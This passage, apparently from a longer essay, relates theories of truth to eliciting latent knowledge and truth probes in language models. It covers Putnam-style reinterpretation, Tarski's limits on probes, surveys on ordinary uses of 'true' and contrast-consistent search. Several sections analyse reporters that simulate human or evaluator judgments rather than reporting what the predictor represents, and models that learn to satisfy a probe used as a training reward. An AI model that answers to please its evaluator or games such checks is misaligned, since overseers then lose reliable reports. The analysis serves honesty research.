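2. They therefore wait at the north door.
3. The thief leaves by the north door.
4. He therefore walks into the guards.

This explanation doesn't use the word "true", and we can give a similar one for the south door or any other door. "True beliefs about thieves help guards catch them" summarizes all these explanations without adding a new cause. *Truth, Disquotation, and Deflationism* defends the view that deflationists can account for success, and dismisses a physically reducible concept of truth as explaining nothing. The dissertation also answers Michael Friedman's claim that we need such a concept to test how reliable our methods are. To test a reporter, a deflationist could count how often it outputs that *p* when *p*, and how often when not *p*.

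The explanation works well for guards because we already know what they believe. Suppose the guard is a robot with ten unlabeled internal states, one of which sends it to the north door. To explain why it catches thieves at all ten doors, we have to say that its sensors put it into this state when a thief approaches the north door, and into a different state for each of the other doors. This systematic match between states and doors explains the robot's success. Deflationists can accept the match, since it concerns what the robot's states mean, but it closely resembles what correspondence theorists meant when they talked about maps.

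*Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth* identifies truth with success. According to the post, we can only find out whether a model corresponds to reality by using it, so correspondence adds nothing to usefulness. The post accepts that which model is better then depends on the goal. Someone designing cannons may do better with Newton's mechanics, which makes the calculations easier, while someone designing satellite navigation systems needs relativity.

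In the vault example, success depends on the goal. If people want footage that shows a diamond, a photograph of it over the camera lens succeeds. If they want to keep the diamond, the photograph fails, but they can find this out only by learning whether the diamond is still there. The pragmatist therefore can't use success to avoid the question of whether the diamond is there.

### Is a standard of translation correspondence under another name?

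The distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator requires facts that don't depend on human judgment. What viewers of the footage conclude doesn't settle where the diamond is. Correspondence theorists, deflationists and the later Habermas can all accept this. Demski remarks in a comment that a pragmatist who equates knowledge with what scientists eventually agree on would rule out, on principle, cases in which the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. But a thief could still remove the diamond by exploiting a fact about transistors that no scientist ever discovers.

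The distinction also requires a standard of correct translation. Without one, we can't say that the predictor represents the diamond as gone, and someone could defend a human simulator as a direct translator that interprets the predictor's states in an unusual way.

This standard arguably brings correspondence back. The examples of the two vaults and the robot guard both depend on a relation between internal states and particular things in the world. If a state is about the north diamond and represents it as gone, then it fits the world as long as that diamond is in fact gone. Anyone who explains all this has explained how the state fits the world, even if they call most of the explanation a theory of translation.

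Deflationists can answer that a theory of meaning is not a theory of truth. Horwich explains meaning by how people use words. Demski gives the example of someone who does arithmetic as we do but writes "@" where we write "2". We can translate "@" as "2" because it has the same role, without first finding the number two in the world. The relation that determines the translation may also vary with the subject, in which case no single relation makes all true statements true. For example, a camera cable may determine which diamond a state is about, but it can't determine what "two" or "not" means in a state.

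To apply the correspondence theory to a predictor, we also have to know already which proposition its activations express. In the modern version set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a proposition corresponds to a fact when both have the same constituents in the same positions. Adopting the theory therefore leaves us with the same work as the deflationary schema, which is to match activations to propositions. The encyclopedia also reports the standing objection that nobody has fully explained what correspondence is.

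But Demski counts observation and action as part of use, along with moving from one sentence to another. He has to, because a system could connect the word "diamond" with many other words and still be unable to identify a diamond. A theory of how words for concrete objects are used will therefore include relations to those objects. Both sides then need much the same facts about cameras, diamonds and activations to check a translation, but they disagree about whether those facts explain truth or only meaning.

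The disagreement matters more in practice when researchers apply a truth direction to new subjects. If all true statements share one relation to the world, a translation that works for cities and diamonds gives some reason to trust the same direction on mathematics or morality. But if the relation that determines meaning varies from one kind of statement to another, researchers have to justify the translation again for each kind.

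## Formal results: what can be proved about agreement, truth and training

Some claims in this debate are precise enough to prove or refute mathematically. For example, Peirce expected that people with different opinions would come to agree if they shared enough evidence. He thought they would also reach the truth. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) quotes his claim that induction "must in the long run produce a convergence (though irregular) to the truth".

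### How shared evidence produces agreement

Probability theory represents an opinion about *p* as a number between 0 and 1. The effect of evidence is easiest to follow if we convert this number into odds, so that 0.9 becomes 9 to 1 and 0.1 becomes 1 to 9. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × *P*(evidence | *p*) / *P*(evidence | not *p*).

Suppose that *p* is "Trained goldfish remember a signal for weeks". A biologist gives *p* a probability of 0.9 and a pet-shop owner gives it 0.1. They watch ten trials together, and each time the fish responds to the signal. They agree that each response is twice as likely if *p* is true as if it is false, whatever happened in the other trials. The ten responses therefore multiply each person's odds on *p* by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The biologist's odds rise from 9:1 to 9,216:1, a probability of about 0.9999. The shop owner's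 odds rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, a probability of about 0.991. Their probabilities were 0.8 apart and now differ by less than 0.01.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, it concerns two people who observe the same endless stream of data. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that they give to everything the stream might contain. The theorem assumes that whenever *P* gives something probability 0, *Q* does too (mathematicians say that *Q* is absolutely continuous with respect to *P*). It follows that, with *Q*-probability 1,

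the largest value of |*P*(*A* | data so far) − *Q*(*A* | data so far)| approaches 0,

where *A* can be any event in the future of the stream. In other words, the person with probabilities *Q* is certain that the two of them will end up making nearly the same predictions about everything they have yet to observe. If the assumption holds in both directions, both people are certain of this. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, gives a short version: rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree if they share enough data.

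A person who gives *p* a probability of 0 is too opinionated, because their odds are 0, and multiplying 0 by 1,024 leaves 0. Peirce's method of tenacity also keeps evidence from changing a belief.

The assumption also excludes people who seem more reasonable. Suppose one researcher is certain that goldfish respond in exactly 60% of trials in the long run, and another is certain that the figure is 70%. Both treat the trials as independent. Any finite series of results is possible on both views, so no result refutes either researcher. But each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency that the other expects, so they will keep assigning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 to a response on the next trial, however many trials they watch.

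Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, calls the standard form of the theorem restrictive and proves a version that covers such cases. Two forecasters repeatedly give probabilities for the whole infinite future. Either their forecasts converge or the data discredit at least one of them. In Vovk's approach to probability, a forecaster is discredited, roughly, if somebody could bet at the forecaster's odds and become as rich as they liked without risking more than their original stake. If goldfish do respond in 60% of trials, the data will discredit the forecaster who insists on 70%.

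The qualifier "with *Q*-probability 1" means that the theorem only describes what one of the two people should expect given their own probabilities. It doesn't guarantee convergence from an outside point of view. Gordon Belot criticized Bayesians for being immodestly certain of their own long-run success. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* responds by treating consensus through shared evidence as a goal that investigators can pursue. If new evidence fails to resolve a conflict between them, the failure can warn them that somebody's opinions were immodest, but investigators who all share a mistaken assumption get no such warning.

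### Agreement about the footage, error about the diamond

The theorem is about predictions of the data stream. For people who watch the vault through a camera, that stream is the footage, so the diamond's location affects their opinions only if it changes the footage.

Suppose the viewers all give tampering a probability of 0.01 before they start watching, and that tampering produces exactly the same footage as an untouched vault. Each frame is then equally likely either way, so each frame multiplies the odds by 1. After a thousand hours, the probability of tampering is still

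(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.01.

Everyone stays 99% sure that the diamond is there whether or not it is, so when a thief has taken it, they all make the human simulator's mistake.

They need not even agree. A more suspicious viewer might start by giving tampering a probability of 0.5. She and the others make identical predictions about the footage, so their opinions about the data stream have already merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. But she will always remain 50% sure that the diamond is in the vault, while they remain 99% sure. Bets of Vovk's kind can't discredit either side, because only the footage can settle those bets.

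If tampered footage flickered slightly more often than genuine footage, each hour of viewing would change the odds a little, and viewers who kept watching would eventually find out whether the footage was genuine. The theorem thus supports Peirce only where the facts keep affecting what inquirers observe, as his method of science requires.

The same difficulty arises for language models trained on text. If two models learn from enough of the same text, they may predict it in nearly the same way, though the theorem doesn't prove this because language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Such agreement would give us no reason to expect their activations to register facts that have never influenced what anyone wrote.

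### Dictionaries that make mistaken answers true

Putnam used mathematical logic to argue that the sentences people accept can't by themselves determine what their words refer to. In logic, an interpretation assigns an object to each name, a set of objects to each description (such as "is in the vault"), and a set of pairs to each relation (such as "covers").

Take a tiny world with three objects. The thief has carried the diamond out of the vault, the photograph and the lens are inside, and the photograph covers the lens. We can now shuffle the objects, putting the lens in the diamond's place, the photograph in the lens's place and the diamond in the photograph's place:

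| Expression | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the lens |
| "the lens" | the lens | the photograph |
| "the photograph" | the photograph | the diamond |
| "is in the vault" | the photograph, the lens | the diamond, the photograph |
| "covers" | photograph–lens | diamond–photograph |

On the usual interpretation, "The diamond is in the vault" is false. On the shuffled one, "the diamond" refers to the lens, which isn't in the set for "is in the vault", so the sentence is still false. "The photograph covers the lens" is still true, because the diamond and the photograph form the pair for "covers". Every other sentence also keeps its truth value, including sentences with "not", "and" or "everything", because the shuffle changes the interpretations of names and descriptions in matching ways. You therefore couldn't tell from a complete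 list of the true sentences which object "the diamond" refers to.

Eliciting latent knowledge raises a version of this problem in which the dictionary links English words to parts of the predictor's network. The three objects are now the predictor's representations of the diamond, the photograph and the lens. People who have seen only the footage train the reporter with three mistaken answers: "The diamond is in the vault", "Nothing covers the lens" and "The photograph is not in the vault". The reporter's dictionary might shuffle the names as in the table but interpret the descriptions in the usual way. According to the predictor, the lens is in the vault, nothing covers the photograph, and the diamond is not in the vault, so all three mistaken answers are true under this dictionary. A reporter using it would translate the predictor's beliefs faithfully by that dictionary and still give people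 exactly the answers they expected.

The general result behind this is Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that if no contradiction follows from a set of sentences in standard first-order logic, some interpretation makes all of them true. Some sets need infinitely many objects, which no real network has, but a finite list of simple answers about named things never needs more objects than it has names. So if the teacher's answers form a consistent list of this kind, a large enough network has an interpretation that makes them all true.

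Training can favor such a dictionary over the right one because a reporter gets feedback only from its teacher. A dictionary that makes the teacher's errors come out true therefore scores better than one that doesn't. When people translate between two human languages, speakers of either language can object to a mistake.

More questions can expose a bad dictionary, provided their answers don't already follow from the earlier ones. A dictionary that makes some sentences true also makes all their logical consequences true, so testing those consequences reveals nothing new. A reporter could avoid exposure altogether by predicting the teacher's answer to each question and constructing a new dictionary that makes that answer true. Such a reporter would technically be a translator, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator.

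A linear probe has much less freedom, since it is limited to one direction in activation space. But a probe with 4,096 weights can still fit almost any way of labeling 4,000 statements "true" or "false", including labels assigned by coin toss. (The exceptions are labelings with only one label and sets of activations that line up in special ways.) A perfect score on a training set of that size is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth, so researchers test probes on statements left out of training. They have also proved that one probing method that uses no labels can fit arbitrary features.

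### What could rule out the wrong dictionaries

The usual reply to Putnam is that words are causally connected to things. People learned the word "diamond" in situations involving diamonds, and they would have learned it differently if those stones had been something else. This causal connection rules out an interpretation on which "the diamond" refers to a lens.

Putnam answered that a theory of causation just adds more sentences, and that we can reinterpret "causes" like any other word. The philosopher David Lewis objected in 1984 that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires the interpretation to fit the actual causes, not just to make the sentence "The interpretation fits the causes" true. Lewis also thought that some sets of objects are more natural than others. The things inside a vault have something in common, whereas the diamond and the photograph form an arbitrary set.

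Lewis's reply seems right to me in the case of a network only insofar as engineers can test it, and they can.

Engineers can change part of the network and see what happens, so they don't have to describe causes to it in words. In the example, the bad dictionary links "the diamond" to the predictor's representation of the lens. Changing the network distinguishes that representation from the other candidate, the representation of the stolen diamond. Removing the lens representation would change the predicted footage completely, but removing the diamond representation would leave it the same, because the camera films only the photograph.

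Lewis's preference for natural sets would not be enough to rule out the bad dictionary, which interprets "is in the vault" and "covers" in the usual way and assigns each name an ordinary object. Engineers could also require the reporter to use one dictionary for every question, and could trace when each representation first appeared in training and which data produced it. Putnam's argument rules out relying on the teacher's answers alone, but it doesn't settle whether such requirements would leave exactly one dictionary.

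### A sentence that a probe must get wrong

Even with the right dictionary, no probe can be correct about every sentence. The reason goes back to Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truths. Logicians state the theorem for arithmetic by giving each sentence σ a code number, ⌜σ⌝, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences. Saitou (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, includes the theorem in this form: no formula True(*x*) is such that, for every sentence σ, σ holds if and only if True(⌜σ⌝) holds. The proof is short:

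1. Assume that there is such a formula.
2. A standard construction then produces a sentence λ that holds if and only if True(⌜λ⌝) does not hold.
3. By the assumption, True(⌜λ⌝) holds if and only if λ holds.
4. So λ holds if and only if λ does not hold, which is a contradiction.

Weaver (2025) states more generally, in *Truth and meaningfulness*, that no consistent formal system of modest expressive power can contain a predicate that satisfies the equivalence schema for all the system's sentences.

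Abel Jansma's *Truth is not a direction* (July 2026) applies this reasoning to truth probes. His example is "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The sentence is true exactly when the probe scores it as false, so either score is wrong. Jansma concludes that no probe we can define on a model's activations captures truth exactly for a language, such as English, that can describe the probe and its outputs.

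Jansma calls the result a paradox, but for a real probe it is an error. The probe computes a score that anyone can inspect. If the score is 0.3, the probe classifies the sentence as false, which is what the sentence says, so the sentence is true and the probe is wrong. If the score is 0.8, the probe classifies the sentence as true, so the sentence is false and the probe is wrong again. Another probe could classify this sentence correctly, but it would misclassify a similar sentence about itself.

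Jansma also tested this on Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model. He took the difference between the average activations of true and false sentences, as Marks and Tegmark had done, and fitted a classifier to how far each sentence lay along that direction. He trained this probe on 120 labeled sentences and tested it on 36 others. It classified 94% of them correctly, and its only mistakes were about arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It also gave an accurate score to "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone didn't confuse it. The results were erratic on sentences like the one about its own score.

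As Jansma emphasizes, this is a toy example. The erratic scores aren't evidence for the theorem, because any score would have been wrong. They may be erratic only because a sentence about a probe is so unlike the 120 training sentences.

Allowing degrees of truth resolves some paradoxes but not others. If "not" turns a truth value *v* into 1 − *v*, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the value ½, since 1 − ½ = ½. Jansma points out that this fails for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". No score is consistent, because if the score is below 0.5, the sentence is completely true and should score 1, and if it is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false and should score 0. Banning sentences that make such sharp claims about scores would avoid the problem but make the language less expressive. Ordinary probes don't use this system of degrees of truth, even though their outputs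 lie between 0 and 1. Weaver instead argues from the same kind of sentence that we should use intuitionistic logic to reason about a truth predicate that applies to all sentences, including those that contain it.

None of this affects "Paris is in France" or "Goldfish forget things within seconds", because neither sentence mentions a probe. Logicians can define truth for restricted parts of a language without contradiction. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) gives the example of arithmetical claims that numbers with a certain property exist, such as "There are two whole numbers whose squares add up to 25". A formula of arithmetic can pick out exactly the true claims of this kind. The contradiction arises only when we require a truth predicate to cover the language in which it occurs. Jansma himself thinks that probes are useful, and notes that Tarski's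 theorem has not seriously held back mathematics.

Tarski's reasoning doesn't favor one theory of truth over another either. Someone who defines truth as ideal agreement has to exclude some sentences, just as deflationists do. One example is "Ideal inquirers would never agree on this sentence." If they would agree on it, they would agree on something false, and if they would not, it is true without their agreement.

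### Why good feedback can't guarantee honesty

Christiano and colleagues described how training might produce a human simulator in a particular kind of network. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a more general result using causal influence diagrams. Arrows in these diagrams connect variables that describe the environment, an AI system's decisions, and the reward it receives in training. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the system has the variable's value when it decides.

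The main example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its decision is the answer. Sunshine is a latent variable for both the system and its developers, because it affects the measurements but neither observes it directly. Since the developers can't check answers about sunshine, the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

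A variable can be latent for one observer but not for another. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet was latent for all of them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. An AI system may also understand shared data better than people do. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that sends its laser measurements to a human. The drone's software can use them to estimate the shapes of nearby objects, but the human can't interpret them.

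They define truthfulness and honesty with two models: one describes how the environment really works, and the other describes how the system believes it works. For a question about a variable *Y*,

- the answer *y* is truthful if and only if *Y* = *y*;
- the answer *y* is honest if and only if no other value of *Y* is more probable, according to the system's own model and what it has observed.

A system that gives sunshine a probability of 0.6, rain 0.2 and fog 0.2 is honest if it answers that the sun is shining, even if it doesn't report how confident it is. In the vault, an honest reporter would give the owner the same answer whether the predictor was 51% or 99% sure that her diamond was safe.

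Honesty and truthfulness can differ if the system lacks information or has a mistaken model. Friedl and colleagues prove that they coincide if the available information determines the right answer and the system is capable enough. The better a system performs across many changes to its environment, the closer its model must be to the real one. Once the errors are small enough, the true answer has a probability above one half in the system's model, so it is the system's best guess. It therefore seems natural to reward true answers in the hope of getting an honest system.

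The evaluator that gives out the rewards can make mistakes in training. If these mistakes are learnable, meaning that the system can predict them, a system that is optimal for the training reward will give dishonest answers on the questions concerned. Raters who occasionally click the wrong button make unpredictable errors, so the true answer usually remains the best guess about what they will reward. But if all the raters believe that goldfish forget things within seconds, a capable system can predict the wrong label and gets more reward by giving the wrong answer.

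The main theorem concerns an evaluator who never makes a mistake in training but would make one in some situation outside it. The proof compares two goals, telling the truth and matching the evaluator's verdict. In the vault, with an evaluator who sees only the footage, the two goals would reward the answers as follows:

| Situation | Answer | Reward for truth | Reward for matching the evaluator |
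|---|---|---|---|
| Training: the thief is in full view | "Gone" | 1 | 1 |
| Training: the thief is in full view | "In the vault" | 0 | 0 |
| Later: a photograph covers the lens | "Gone" | 1 | 0 |
| Later: a photograph covers the lens | "In the vault" | 0 | 1 |

In training, the same answers are best whether a system pursues truth or the evaluator's verdict, so a system that pursues the verdict everywhere also performs perfectly there by the standard of truth. If the training method doesn't favor one perfect system over another, it may produce this one, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator. They conclude that no training strategy that depends only on behavior guarantees an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

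The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It assumes that, for all the developers know, the training method may output either system, so it doesn't imply that an honest system is impossible, or even unlikely. Real training methods are biased, for example toward functions that are easier for a network to compute. If translating the predictor's beliefs were easier than simulating people, training might reliably produce an honest reporter. But nobody could establish this from the feedback, and the bias could just as well favor the simulator.

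In another respect the result is stronger than it looks, because its assumptions make the problem easier. Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and its developers use the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. There is no need for a dictionary, so the problem that Putnam's argument raises doesn't come up. Honesty still isn't guaranteed. (The proof that honesty and truthfulness coincide also assumes that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward, which would not hold if the owner called the police after hearing that her diamond was gone.)

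### Feedback from an ideal community

Friedl and colleagues allow the evaluator to be any mechanism, so we can ask what would happen if the feedback came from a community like those Peirce or the early Habermas described. We can suppose that this community meets all four of Habermas's conditions, updates its opinions perfectly and investigates each training question for as long as it likes.

The ideal community's feedback would be better than that of paid raters. The community would label the sentence about goldfish correctly, so a system that imitated popular opinion would lose reward. But the theorem still applies if the community could be wrong about some situation outside training, such as perfect tampering when it has only the footage. Training might therefore produce a simulator of the ideal community.

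The same limit applies to a probe's labels. To distinguish a direction for truth from one for what the ideal community would agree on, researchers would need statements that the community gets wrong, and the community could not label those correctly.

The theorem does not apply if the community could never be wrong. Simulating the community would then amount to telling the truth, but real developers could not consult a community with access to every fact.

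### What changes when people can read the internals

Engineers who could identify the predictor's representation of the diamond could alter it without changing the predicted footage. This would change an honest reporter's answer but not a human simulator's.

The impossibility theorem doesn't cover a training method that uses this kind of evidence, because such a method can treat two systems differently even when they behave alike. Friedl and colleagues propose that future research use interpretability methods, which study a network's internal workings, to provide feedback.

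But engineers first have to find the representation of the diamond, and for this they need the right dictionary.

Rewarding a model for its probe score makes the probe part of the evaluator. Training then can't distinguish an honest model from one that gives the same answers and gets the same scores by other means. If the probe errs in some situation outside training, the model may learn to satisfy the probe there. Using a probe only to examine a finished model doesn't create this incentive.

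## Surveys: what people mean by the word true

A language model learns the word "true" from the people who wrote its training text. If they call a statement true only when it fits the facts, the word marks a single property. If they also use it for statements that are sincere or well supported, the model learns from a mixture of uses. In *Intuitive Theories of Truth*, Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that training could teach models to mimic people's everyday standards of truth. Researchers have studied those standards since the 1930s.

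### Asking people what truth is

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss noticed that his colleagues often made claims about what ordinary people think truth is. Asay's *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth* describes a study, published in 1938, in which Næss and his interviewers questioned 300 people who were not professional philosophers. They asked for examples of truths and asked whether everything true has something in common and whether truth is absolute. Næss chose interviewers who knew little about the topic so that they wouldn't steer the conversation. He found supporters for every theory that philosophers had discussed but no majority for any of them, and concluded that it is nonsensical to speak of the common-sense view of truth.

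Asay accepts this conclusion but rejects Næss's further claim that people mean different things by the word, because people can hold different theories about the same thing. Correspondence theorists and deflationists disagree about what truth is, but if that gave them different concepts, their century of debate would not have been about the same thing. In *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, Reuter and Brun (2022) see another weakness in the interviews, because people can use a word competently and still be bad at explaining what it means.

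In a 2013 study that Reuter and Brun summarize, Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski asked people they recruited online a narrower question. Some participants read that Anna had calculated that 30 + 55 = 85. Others read that Bruno had painted his house the color of a clear summer sky and claimed that it was blue. Everyone then rated the sentence "If a claim reports how the world is, then it is true" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.63 after the story about the house and 2.81 after the one about the sum.

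People thus seem to find correspondence more natural for houses than for numbers, though 3.63 is only mild agreement. The rating also can't distinguish correspondence from deflationism, because a deflationist can accept the sentence too. If Bruno claims that his house is blue, and it is blue, then his claim is true by the equivalence schema. And because the participants were judging a theory, we can't tell from their ratings whether they would have called Bruno's claim false if the house had been green.

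### A watch that was no longer in the safe

Reuter and Brun tested how people apply the word "true". Each participant read one of two stories. In one, a watch collector named Maria bought a 1990 Rolex a few years ago, so she tells a friend that she has it in her safe. She then opens the safe and discovers that a burglar has taken it. In the other, a man's friend told him a few hours earlier that she would go to a party, so he says that she is there, but she has changed her plans. Participants then answered a question such as "Was Maria's answer true or false?", with "not sure" as a third option.

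The experiment had 91 English-speaking participants. Among those who read about the watch, 57% chose "true", as did 60% of those who read about the party. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. Reuter and Brun repeated the experiment with 100 other people and spelled out the claim in the question, in case the word "answer" had been unclear. This time 64% of the 50 people who read about the watch chose "true", and 46% of the 50 who read about the party did.

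The watch story has the same structure as the missing diamond case. Like the human simulator, the collector answers from evidence that was good until a thief made it misleading. Roughly half of the participants were willing to call such an answer true.

Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is probably ambiguous. Some people use it for statements that fit the facts, and others use it for statements that cohere with the speaker's other beliefs. Philosophers who define truth by coherence usually have in mind a much larger body of beliefs than one person's. Coherence with one speaker's beliefs is also different from consensus, whether actual or idealized.

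A "false" answer doesn't support only the correspondence theory. Deflationists would also call the collector's claim false, because the watch isn't in the safe, and so would Peirce, because anyone who looked inside would agree that it was gone. In these stories, the facts differ from what the speaker's evidence suggests, but not from what ideal inquirers would conclude. To test that second difference, the story would have to end like the case of the burnt vault, so that participants could learn of the theft only from the narrator. If most people still called the collector's claim false, ordinary use would count against any account that limits ideal inquirers to the surviving evidence.

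### Judging the speaker instead of the statement

The obvious objection is that participants who chose "true" were answering an easier question. They may have meant that the collector was honest, that she had good reasons for her answer, that it was proper for her to give it, or that it was "true for her".

There is evidence that people associate the word "true" with honesty. Huber, Künstle and Reuter, in *Tracing Truth Through Conceptual Scaling*, asked 149 people to list three characteristic features of "truth", "true" or "falsehood". About 70% of those given "truth" or "true" wrote "honest", and only about 40% mentioned facts, reality or similar. Oktar and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reached opposite verdicts on a statement depending on whether its source was trying to inform or to deceive, even though they knew exactly how accurate it was.

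Reuter and Brun tested the objection with the watch story and 137 new participants. Of those asked only whether the collector's answer was true or false, 71% said "true". A second group first had to say whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge. Everyone said yes, so they had less reason to use the next question to make the same point, and the share who said "true" fell to 51%. In a third group, 45% agreed that her answer was "correct", a word that people rarely use to mean "correct for her".

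The drop from 71% to 51% is only marginally significant, but it suggests that some people had been judging the speaker. Reuter and Brun emphasize that half of the second group still chose "true". When asked to explain their choice, only 4 of the 22 people in this group who had said "true" seemed to be thinking of honesty. Others wrote things like "It was true based on the information she had at the time". Reuter and Brun count such answers as evidence for coherence, but someone who meant that the collector had good reasons, or that the answer was true for her, could have written the same sentence.

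An earlier experiment of theirs is better evidence that people weren't just judging the speaker's honesty. They reversed the stories so that the answer fitted the facts but not what the speaker had learned. In one, the collector has forgotten buying the Rolex and says she doesn't have it. The burglar has taken it, so her answer is honest and, by luck, right. Of the people who read this version, 54% called her answer false and only 35% called it true, though people judging her honesty should have said "true". The details of the story matter, since 65% did say "true" in the reversed party story. People may still have been judging whether her answer was reasonable, because someone who forgets buying a Rolex has no good grounds for denying that she owns one.

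Huber and colleagues also tried to measure how people relate truth to other concepts without asking them to judge a story. Participants saw three words at a time, such as "truth", "fact" and "honesty", and chose which of two was more similar to the third. An algorithm turned each person's choices into a map on which similar words lie close together. The maps of 194 people best matched the map of an imaginary correspondence theorist, followed by a map based on honesty and transparency, and then one based on coherence.

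According to Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026), a later study in the journal *Cognition* used such maps for 200 people and found that 55% came closest to correspondence. Three months later, the researchers gave 128 of the same people a version of the party story. Of these, 68 answered "false" and 60 answered "true", and the maps predicted individual answers modestly well. So the answers don't seem to be mere guesses or slips, because they partly reflect associations that the same people had months before.

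### "Is it true what Maria said?"

Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective* (2025), showed how much depends on the question. In their party story, Maria tells Peter that Tom is at the party because Tom had told her he would be. A second story has the same structure but concerns a man who should be at a job interview in Boston. They recruited 481 English speakers and excluded 46 who failed a control question. One of the control questions was simply whether Tom was at the party, so everyone they kept knew that he wasn't. Each person answered one of six questions about truth:

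| Question | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

The more the question draws attention to Maria, the more people say yes. Of those who said yes to any of the six, 76% reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who said no. Those who said yes also rated the speaker's honesty as more important to their answer, at 3.65 against 2.81 on a five-point scale.

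Correspondence and coherence theories both predict the answer "no" here, so the 3% doesn't prove that people are correspondence theorists when the question leaves out the speaker. Someone who judges truth by coherence would compare "Tom is at the party" with their own beliefs, and having read the story, they believe that he isn't there. Reuter and Brun had deliberately avoided this form of the question.

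The 40% is more awkward for deflationists, who think we need "true" to endorse what somebody said without repeating it. The respondents in that 40% agreed that what Maria said was true, although she had said that Tom was at the party and they knew he was not. If one of them told engineers that everything a reporter said last night was true, the engineers could not conclude that the diamond was in the vault just because the reporter had said so. A deflationist can answer that these respondents were speaking loosely.

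Ricciardi and Reuter discuss four explanations. The word "true" may have two senses, and mentioning a speaker may bring out the second. It may have one sense that always depends on somebody's information, and the question changes only whose information counts. It may mean "fits the facts", while charitable listeners silently add "given what she knew". Or people may confuse "true" with "truthful". Philosophers care which explanation is right because, under the last two, the word itself means only "fits the facts". A language model learns from the sentences people produce, which could look much the same under all four explanations.

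### Other languages and other topics

Ricciardi and Reuter cite follow-up experiments that also found the split in German and Mandarin. In groups of about 80 people each, 47% of English speakers, 51% of German speakers and 72% of Mandarin speakers called Maria's answer about the party true. The higher Mandarin figure may reflect a different idea of truth, or it may reflect the choice of word, since Mandarin has several that could translate "true".

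The same people read about a student who gives the wrong chemical formula for sugar because her father taught it to her. Only 13% of the English speakers, 13% of the German speakers and 30% of the Mandarin speakers called her answer true. More than a third of the English speakers said "true" about the party and "false" about the sugar, so the different answers don't simply reflect two kinds of people. People may require scientific claims to match the facts and be more lenient about everyday ones. But the two sources also differ in quality. Tom is the best authority on his own plans, while a father may know no chemistry, so people would also give this pattern of answers if they were judging whether the speaker had good grounds.

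### From the word to the network

Nearly all these participants volunteered through online platforms, and most of the data come from responses to a handful of short stories. *That's not my truth!* (Avendaño, Holford and colleagues, 2026) used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, but it studied how relativism about truth relates to political polarization. A better sample would make the percentages more reliable, but they still wouldn't be evidence about what truth is. Even if everyone had called Maria's answer true, Tom would still not have been at the party. Asay distinguishes the word "true" and people's beliefs about truth from truth itself, and surveys measure only the first two.

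The surveys also don't show what a network represents. People's mixed usage is a reason to suspect that a direction found with the labels "true" and "false" combines whether a statement fits the facts, whether the speaker is sincere and how good the evidence is. But a network can use context to distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, as it must with "bank". Researchers who train probes on sentences such as "Paris is in France" also base their labels on the facts and mention no speaker, which is close to the question that only 3% answered with "yes". The network could still learn a mixture of senses from the training text, or from raters who judge whether a model's *answer* is truthful. Developers could easily reduce the risk from raters by asking them whether the diamond is in the vault, without using the word "true".

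Researchers could test for blending directly with four versions of the party story, in which Tom is or isn't at the party and had or hadn't told Maria that he would be there. Each version would state plainly where Tom is and end with "Tom is at the party", and the probe would score that last sentence. If the score changes only with Tom's location, this counts against blending. If it also rises when Maria had good evidence, even though the story says that Tom stayed at home, the direction is at least partly about justification. Further versions in which Maria lies would test for sincerity in the same way. The researchers would have to check that the model can say where Tom is in each version, because otherwise a higher score might only mean that the model got his location wrong.

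They could then change the last sentence to "Maria's answer was true". If the score rose with her evidence only for this sentence, it would match the way many people talk and would do little harm to someone who asks about the diamond directly. If the score for "Tom is at the party" rose as well, a probe on the predictor might rate "The diamond is in the vault" higher just because the footage was convincing.

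## Probe experiments: truth against what people actually believe

To find out whether a truth direction follows the facts or people's opinions, researchers need statements on which the two differ. The early experiments mostly lacked them.

### A probe trained without human labels

One way to keep human opinion out of a probe is to train it without human labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes–no question into two texts, *x*⁺, which answers yes, and *x*⁻, which answers no, and recorded a model's activations for both. From the "yes" activations they subtracted the average of all the "yes" texts, and from the "no" activations the average of all the "no" texts, so that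 the probe couldn't simply detect the word "yes". They then trained a probe *p* to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}².
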